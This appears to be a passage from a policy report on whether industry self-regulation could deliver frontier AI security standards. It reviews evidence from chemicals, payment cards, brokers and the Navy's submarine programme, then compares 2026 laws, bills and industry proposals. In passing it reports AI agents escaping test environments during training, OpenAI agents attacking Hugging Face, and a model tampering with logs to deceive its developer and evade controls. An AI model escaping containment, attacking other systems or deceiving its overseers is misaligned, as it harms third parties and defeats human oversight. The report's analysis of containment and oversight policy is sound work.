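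Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement wasn't statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with its own record before and after it joined or left. Few companies changed status, so this was a weak test. The safer conclusion is that membership didn't speed up improvement, rather than that it slowed improvement down.

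The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But non-members started to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old rate. Without data on non-members, the association could easily have presented the fall in emissions as the programme's achievement. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might have helped indirectly by turning public attention to companies outside it, but they could not establish this.

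Another possible explanation is that companies joined because they found pollution harder to reduce, in which case their slow progress would be weak evidence of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but shouldn't directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier draft found no reliable average effect in most versions of the analysis and increases of 7 to 9% in several. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later paper found the reduction the programme was meant to produce.

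#### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists got a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 per 100. Preventing even that many would save $180 million a year. Their main method assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making companies more likely to join. This may not be true, because changing a plant's equipment to reduce pollution may also make it safer.

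From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification, the kind of outside check critics had wanted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared changes in accidents at member companies and other companies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) made the equivalent comparison for emissions. Neither study found a statistically significant effect of certification.

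| Study | Sample | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities | 1987–1996 | Members improved no faster, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants | 1988–2001 | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants | 1988–2001 | Membership prevented 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities | 1996–2010 | Certification had no significant effect on accidents |
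| *Third-Party Certification* | 821 plants | 1996–2010 | Certification had no discernible effect on emissions |

A plausible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the plant. If so, sharing good practice helps when a company already wants the result, but much less when the benefit goes to somebody else. A voluntary standard for frontier AI would then be more promising for protecting weights than for keeping agents out of other people's systems.

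The results on certification count against the view that outside audits work by themselves. They don't prove that certification is useless, because serious accidents are rare and researchers could easily miss a moderate effect. The content of the codes may also matter. A certifier can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme even if the programme reduces very little waste, so an audit can't make up for a weak requirement.

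More than 150 companies took part in Responsible Care in 2023 and reported lower injury rates and decreases in certain emissions, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. These are the industry's own figures, and a decline among members is not much evidence of the programme's effect, since emissions also fell sharply among non-members in the 1990s.

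### Payment cards

PCI DSS, like a possible AI security standard, is meant to keep out people who are trying to get in. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, issued it to replace their separate rules. Its requirements include encryption, access control and regular testing.

Large merchants normally get a yearly assessment from an approved assessor, whom they often pay. Most small merchants fill in a questionnaire. The results go to the merchant's bank or the card companies, and the public doesn't see the full report. If a merchant fails, the card companies can fine its bank, which can pass the fine on to the merchant. The merchant can ultimately lose the ability to take cards, which for most shops would be about as serious as losing a licence.

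Passing an assessment has not prevented some very large thefts. Heartland Payment Systems passed one in 2008, and in January 2009 it disclosed a breach that exposed more than 100 million cards. Target passed in September 2013. Attackers who got in with a contractor's login stole about 40 million card numbers that November and December, and staff failed to act on alerts from the company's security software. AI developers also had trouble with contractors and alerts in 2026.

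After the Heartland breach, Visa maintained that no company had been compliant when it was breached. Visa may have been right, because a company can stop following a rule the day after the assessor leaves. But if investigators treat every breach as proof that the company wasn't compliant, no breach can count as evidence against the standard.

A more useful measure would be how often companies that pass the assessments are breached, compared with similar companies that don't. Nobody appears to have measured this convincingly. Large merchants face the strictest assessments but are also the most attractive targets, so a simple comparison could make the assessments look harmful. Card fraud is not a good measure either, because chip cards made stolen numbers less useful for counterfeiting.

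The two breaches show that passing a yearly assessment is weak evidence of security on any particular day. Nobody counts the attacks the standard stopped, so the breaches are not evidence that merchants would have been equally safe without it.

### Brokers

FINRA has much stronger powers than the other bodies. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, so leaving means giving up that business. FINRA writes detailed rules, examines its members, and can demand documents and testimony. It can also fine, suspend or expel them.

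The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a member can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members' fees provide most of FINRA's income, but people from outside the industry hold more seats on its board than people from within it. Investors can look up a broker's disciplinary record in a public database, although examination reports are normally confidential.

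FINRA's effect is difficult to measure because very few comparable brokers operate outside it. The number of fines it issues is a poor guide, since more fines could mean either more misconduct or better enforcement. The SEC also has its own inspectors and investigators, who could be responsible for a fall in misconduct.

FINRA had strong powers but didn't stop Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage had belonged to it and its predecessor for decades. The SEC didn't stop him either, and his investment fraud continued until it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA argued that the fraud took place in Madoff's investment advisory business, which was outside its authority. A standard for AI developers could have the same gap if it covered a company's own servers but not the tests that contractors run for the company.

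### An organisation that policed itself

The US Navy is the strongest example in favour of self-governance. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat, according to the National Commission. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE within 54 days. When the commission published its report nearly half a century later, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under the programme.

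At the old rate, it would have lost about 15 submarines over that time. Better technology probably explains part of the difference, because the earlier period includes many older and simpler boats. But the programme also changed who could make decisions. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third authority checks compliance.

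A frontier developer could copy this structure without waiting for a shared standard. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards but leadership can reject them, so the separation is weaker than in the Navy. The Navy also has no competitors or investors pressing it to launch a submarine early. Its record shows that strict internal control can work, but is weaker evidence that a company in a commercial race would maintain it.

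### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when a commitment to self-regulate led to better conduct at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They found that facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less likely if they had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

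They also found that facilities followed through more often when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps companies that sign up only to escape a threat lose interest once it has passed. A government that wants a voluntary AI standard to work might therefore do better to inspect companies regularly than to force them to sign during a political crisis.

### Would the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

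#### Power behind the body

King and Lenox attribute INPO's success partly to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The SEC backs FINRA. In the payment-card industry, the pressure to comply comes from private companies whose networks merchants need. Responsible Care had neither kind of support in its early years, and its effect on pollution was disappointing.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NRC's licences and resident inspectors. Cloud providers could enforce a standard as the card companies do, by refusing to host a developer that failed an audit. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and develop frontier models, so they would be punishing their own competitors. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties that an industry can impose on its members. This problem would be smaller if a public authority made the final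 decision.

Voluntary membership also attracts companies for the wrong reasons. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the main challenges. An AI developer with poor security might join to look as safe as everyone else, do as little as possible afterwards, and benefit from the reputation that more careful members had earned. Outsiders could tell careful members from careless ones only if someone published comparable results.

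An organisation that checks companies' safety should also avoid lobbying for them. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety practices for the oil industry, but for years it also resisted a US rule that would have required offshore operators to have complete safety management systems. It opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks, according to the National Commission. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chair, favoured a body like INPO for oil drilling, but wanted it "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (*Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, Insurance Journal, 2010). INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, which its members fund, would need a similar separation before it could credibly judge them.

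#### Results that peers can see

INPO's ranking puts pressure on chief executives because the other executives at the meeting understand it. A similar meeting of AI executives would be easy to arrange because there are so few of them. They could compare how quickly each company fixed serious security weaknesses, or how often testers managed to get a dummy file out of its network, without seeing each other's network maps.

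Close inspection by peers would be harder for AI developers than for nuclear utilities. Government regulation limited competition between utilities, so they had little to gain from learning each other's methods. AI developers compete directly, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn valuable techniques even while checking security in good faith. Independent inspectors could do the detailed work and give the executives only the comparison.

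#### Losses that members share

Nuclear utilities had a strong reason to worry about each other's safety. The National Commission reported that public reaction to Three Mile Island had stopped the US industry from expanding for more than three decades. Airlines also lose passengers if people stop trusting air travel.

The incidents of 2026 have not had an effect on that scale. OpenAI announced a more capable model seven weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face ended. Customers can also switch to another developer after an accident, so a rival might gain business from it. A much worse accident could change this by provoking restrictions on every developer, and fear of such restrictions may already make companies more cooperative. But designing a standard that depends on this fear would be unwise, because the fear tends to fade when nothing goes wrong for a few years.

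#### Attackers, speed and rival states

Attackers study security checks for weaknesses, and an AI agent trying to leave a test environment might do the same, but a reactor does not. Lessons from other industries about sharing accident reports therefore transfer better to AI security than evidence that particular checks reduce accidents. PCI DSS is the closest of the five cases because it also has to work against attackers, but the evidence for its effectiveness is weak.

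AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean roughly a twelvefold increase in the 17 months between two INPO evaluations. That interval might suit inspections of a building's physical defences, but the test environments inside it would need checking far more often.

Rivalry between states makes it harder to include every important developer. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a 1989 meeting in Moscow. They could exchange safety advice without giving away much of military value. Advice on stopping an AI agent from escaping might be similarly safe for the US and China to share. Details of how a company protects its weights would be much more sensitive,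 because the other country's intelligence services may be among the attackers.

#### How anyone would know it worked

Researchers could test Responsible Care because thousands of plants filed public emissions reports. King and Lenox point out that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI would be one of them, because it has few companies, rapidly changing technology and no public measure of security. If every developer adopted a standard at once, there would also, as with INPO, be no non-members for comparison.

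Counting thefts wouldn't help much in judging whether a standard works. Suppose again that five developers each have a 10% yearly chance of losing their weights, and that a standard reduces it to 3%. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 93% to 53%. That would be a large improvement, but a theft would still be slightly more likely than not, and if one happened, critics would probably say the standard had failed. Five years without a known theft wouldn't settle the question either, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

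As crashes became rare, aviation safety staff learned more from near misses and data on ordinary flights. A shared AI body could do the same by running regular drills and recording how often a test agent escapes, how long staff take to notice, and whether they then stop the run. If the drills began before the new requirements took effect, the body would have a baseline for later results. It could also stagger the start dates of some requirements across companies, which would give researchers a small comparison group for a few months.

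## Who would write and enforce the standard

Somebody would have to order those drills and insist on them when a company refused. By December 2026 there were four options: a body run by the developers, a government testing institute, legislatures, and a set of promises that company heads made at the White House. These options could be combined. Card companies wrote the payment-card standard, for example, but approved assessors check compliance with it.

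### A body run by the developers

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

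Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Some news aggregators have since claimed that it has launched, but as of early December there is no reliable confirmation.

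Certifying auditors may be the most useful of these jobs, because qualified auditors are scarce and outsiders can't easily tell good ones from bad ones. The reported list doesn't include protecting weights or containing models during training. Tests just before release would come too late to prevent the theft of an unreleased model or an escape during training like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May.

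The companies modelled the new authority on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, but nobody has said what the new authority could do to a developer that broke its rules. An expelled developer could keep training and selling models unless its customers, insurers or cloud providers cared about membership.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that this idea lost momentum because too few people in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order. The companies' initial preference is some evidence that they don't simply want to keep the government out, although they risk little by asking for oversight if the government is unlikely to agree.

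### Government institutes

CAISI, the US testing institute, has had voluntary agreements with developers since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI is part of NIST, which is also writing the AI security overlays, so one agency could in principle write the requirements and test developers against them. But the overlays are optional, a developer can decline to work with CAISI, and CAISI can't fine anyone.

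The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is not seeking to mandate requirements either, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It offers instead to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. These include having no legal powers to get access to models, no "enforceable containment", and no power to stop a dangerous model.

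Governments can sometimes act without a standard. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. But without a written rule, a developer can't easily know in advance which failures will lead to a suspension, or what it must fix to end one.

### Laws already passed

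The European Union has gone furthest toward such a standard. Its AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. The requirement covers the physical infrastructure as well as the model.

An auditor would struggle to check whether security is "adequate" without more detail, much of which a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 supplies. Signatories must specify which attackers they mean to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. The Code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as encrypted storage and strict limits on access, but a developer may replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable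 one. This is sensible for theft, because a thief would gain little.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Act still applies to Meta, which declined to sign the Code.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights. The law makes each developer's commitments legally binding but doesn't require all developers to make the same ones.

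The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about the cost of a moderate (AAL-2) audit. A single fine would therefore hardly affect a company this size, though several violations and the bad publicity might.

SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the attack probably wouldn't have qualified on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute whether tampering with logs meets that test.

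The law's effect will depend largely on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits, but only from 2028, according to a summary of Tam, in *United States*. These audits check whether a developer complies with its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass honestly.

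Two other California bills were mostly about who would do the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither is among the state laws in the summary of Tam's article. SB 813's legal protection would attract developers, but if a certifier were lax, the people harmed could lose both the safeguard certification was meant to provide and part of their right to compensation.

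### The FRONTIER Act and other plans

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

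| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model before or at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit |
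| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The framework must cover how the developer protects unpublished weights. The bill doesn't specify any controls, but it would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for all frameworks. If those requirements were precise, they would amount to a shared security standard, but if they only repeated the bill's headings, the result would be much like California's.

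A licensed verifier would have a broader job than an auditor because it would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor test for security because a very useful model could pass it with badly protected weights, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the benefits.

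The licensing rules are better. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

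The bill also defines an incident more broadly than California does. It counts any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

A developer could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report that was 30 days late could cost it $30 million. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend a model for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one, and could renew the final order only after a new finding. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, though neither penalties nor suspensions would recover stolen weights.

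The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, which may become a problem as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a developer could reproduce a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations with a quarter of the computing power 16 months later, and the law would not cover the new model. The bill does count computing used for later fine-tuning, which reduces the problem.

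#### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is a bill that will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't yet agreed to the changes. She has published an outline but not the full text.

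Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, while Donald Trump remains president. At a panel on 1 December, a Republican state lawmaker and a privacy campaigner both said they doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers its own draft bill. It would require independent evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model instead of issuing the order itself. A legal expert quoted by CNA called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a court order would protect developers from arbitrary suspensions, but a judge would have to rule very quickly to stop agents that had already escaped.

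#### Australia

Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 has broader security duties than the US bills. Companies would have to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", which would include the training runs and tests where the escapes of 2026 happened. Piper Alderman lists five further duties:

- identifying and managing serious risks
- allowing independent evaluation
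- notifying the government of incidents rapidly
- publishing a safety and security framework
- keeping up with revised standards

A new regulator would enforce these rules with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has promised "significant penalties" but hasn't published their size, a start date or a test for which models count as frontier AI. The plan is the most relevant to containment, but these missing details make it one of the least settled.

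### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the accord's commitments as internal model evaluations, independent external audits and board-level oversight.

The accord includes xAI, which isn't in the Frontier Model Forum, but leaves out two of the Forum's members, Amazon and Microsoft. It has no legal penalties and sets no common security requirements for auditors to check, so two signatories could keep their promises in very different ways. In its favour, companies agreed to outside audits in a single meeting, whereas Illinois won't require them until 2028.

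The White House then created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. Its work includes standards, cybersecurity and how AI companies report breaches, so its report, due around February 2027, could make parts of the accord firmer.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | What it requires on security | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
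| Standards Authority (planned) | Companies that join | Not announced | Probably auditors it certifies | Not announced |
| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | No common requirements | Government testers, who mostly study what models can do | No penalty |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | "Adequate" protection, with details in the Code | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
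| California, New York and Illinois | Mainly large developers | A published framework that the developer writes and must follow | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | A framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
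| Australian plan | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Controls at every stage of development and use | New regulator | "Significant penalties", not yet set |
| White House accord | Six signatories | No common requirements | Outside auditors and company boards | No legal penalty |

Only the EU has both detailed security measures and large fines in force, and even there the detailed measures are voluntary.

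### Cartels, moats and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the biggest companies setting them. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but the danger he describes is familiar.

Companies that help set a standard can use it to shut out competitors. In the early 1980s, a private US fire-safety association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the steel company behind the campaign wasn't immune from antitrust liability. A group of AI developers could similarly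 push for a security standard that requires, for example, a kind of data centre that only they own.

The obvious remedy is to limit the founders' power, for example with a FINRA-style outside majority on the board and a right of appeal. Gomez's description would be hard to dismiss if the planned authority gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a majority of votes and published none of its reasoning.

#### What rivals may already agree on

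US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, but they usually judge technical standards by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies stated that sharing information about cyber threats, if properly designed, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

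An agreement among developers to require two people to approve any transfer of weights would therefore probably be lawful today. Each company could still compete on price, quality and speed of release. Competition law becomes a more serious obstacle in two other cases. If cloud companies jointly refused to host a developer that had failed an audit, the developer could call this a boycott by its competitors. If developers agreed to delay new models, they would be restricting what customers could buy.

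An agreement among developers to delay might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous could have their defence rejected for the same reason.

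Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. For ordinary security rules, the waiver would mainly give companies legal certainty, which matters because a company that loses a private antitrust case must pay three times the damage. The waiver would matter much more for joint limits on training or release.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he warned this could look like "moat digging", where established companies use rules to keep out newcomers. His suspicion is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, but a weaker argument against a security standard, because most of the standard doesn't seem to need an exemption.

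A waiver could also include safeguards. A House amendment from June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee, would have withheld protection from companies that the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission found to be acting in bad faith. It would also have preserved private parties' right to sue over conduct outside the exemption.

Going without government oversight could increase the antitrust risk. FINRA's rules have some protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises them. A purely private authority that punished a developer would have much less protection, so its lawyers might advise it against punishing any developer.

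### Costs for smaller and open-weight developers

A $1 million yearly audit would cost $3 million over three years. That is 0.3% of the $1 billion in AI spending that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but 6% for a company that had spent only $50 million. Under the bill's tiers, the smaller company would not have to pay for the audit. Shielded buildings and vetted staff would cost far more than an audit, so the most demanding requirements would need even higher thresholds.

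Thieves could then look for a capable model at an exempt company with few defences. An exemption for models less capable than one already free to download, like the exemption in the EU's Code, would avoid this and still spare most small developers. A small company with an unusually dangerous model would still be covered, and governments or larger developers could help pay for its audits.

A security standard would burden open-weight developers less than rules about misuse would. Developers don't have to guard weights they have already published, so the extra work would mainly be protecting the weights before release and containing the model during tests. A rule that safeguards must keep working after release would be much harder to meet, and might in practice ban open release, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

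The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment. This seems proportionate, since a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already copied.

### Whether a voluntary body would displace law

Bill Gates and others have said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. Critics of the planned authority also worry that an industry body could make matters worse by reducing lawmakers' urgency to regulate. The worry has some basis, since the oil industry's trade association wrote safety practices but resisted compulsory ones.

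Waiting for legislation may leave developers without a shared security standard for years. The White House helped stop even a modest frontier AI bill in Utah this year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate after the administration said it was "categorically opposed". An industry body could at least write and test requirements that legislators later adopt. Whether it helps or hinders legislation probably depends on whether its members support making those requirements compulsory.

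Federal law can also displace stronger state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft proposing a three-year ban on certain state AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill had failed, said three years is "a lifetime in AI". In a letter opposing the draft, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the ban to challenge state measures in court.

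The FRONTIER Act as introduced has a narrower ban on state laws, which covers risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement on Capitol Releases, but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. Developers would have at least a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks, so the bill could temporarily reduce protection if the state rules ended on the first day.

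Trahan's rewrite would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Courts would then have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours but only from companies with revenue over $1 billion, while the federal rule gave all frontier developers 72 hours. The state's rule would be stricter on timing but would cover fewer developers.

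### Rules across borders

Matt Schruers, who heads a tech trade group, argues that conflicting state rules raise costs, particularly for small companies. He would like auditors to measure companies against objective standards, perhaps from the International Organization for Standardization.

Rules can differ without conflicting. The EU's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, New York gives them three and California usually 15. A developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting within three days, though it would still have to fill in several forms. Rules conflict when obeying one means breaking another, as would happen if Australia's regulator demanded access to a model's internals and a US export rule forbade the developer to provide it.

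Countries could avoid much of this by adopting the same technical standard and each enforcing it themselves. One audit could then serve several regulators, which would also reduce the number of outsiders who see a developer's defences. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, but they have not yet agreed on anything this specific.

#### Chinese developers

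The planned authority and the White House accord involve only American companies, but the laws apply more widely. The EU's Act applies to a foreign company that puts a model on the EU market, the FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and Australia's plan applies to any frontier AI company that wants to operate there.

Enforcement is harder. A regulator can fine or exclude a Chinese company that has local customers and offices, but it has very little leverage over one that only publishes weights for download. Some capable Chinese models may also be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because their developers train efficiently or use the outputs of stronger models.

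American developers might object that binding rules would let Chinese rivals catch up. This is a fair objection to requirements that slow research, such as the SL5 draft's restrictions on working with weights. It is a much weaker objection to basic protection against theft, because a rival that can steal an American model doesn't need to build its own to catch up. Containment rules would also protect people from harm by American developers' own agents, whatever China did.
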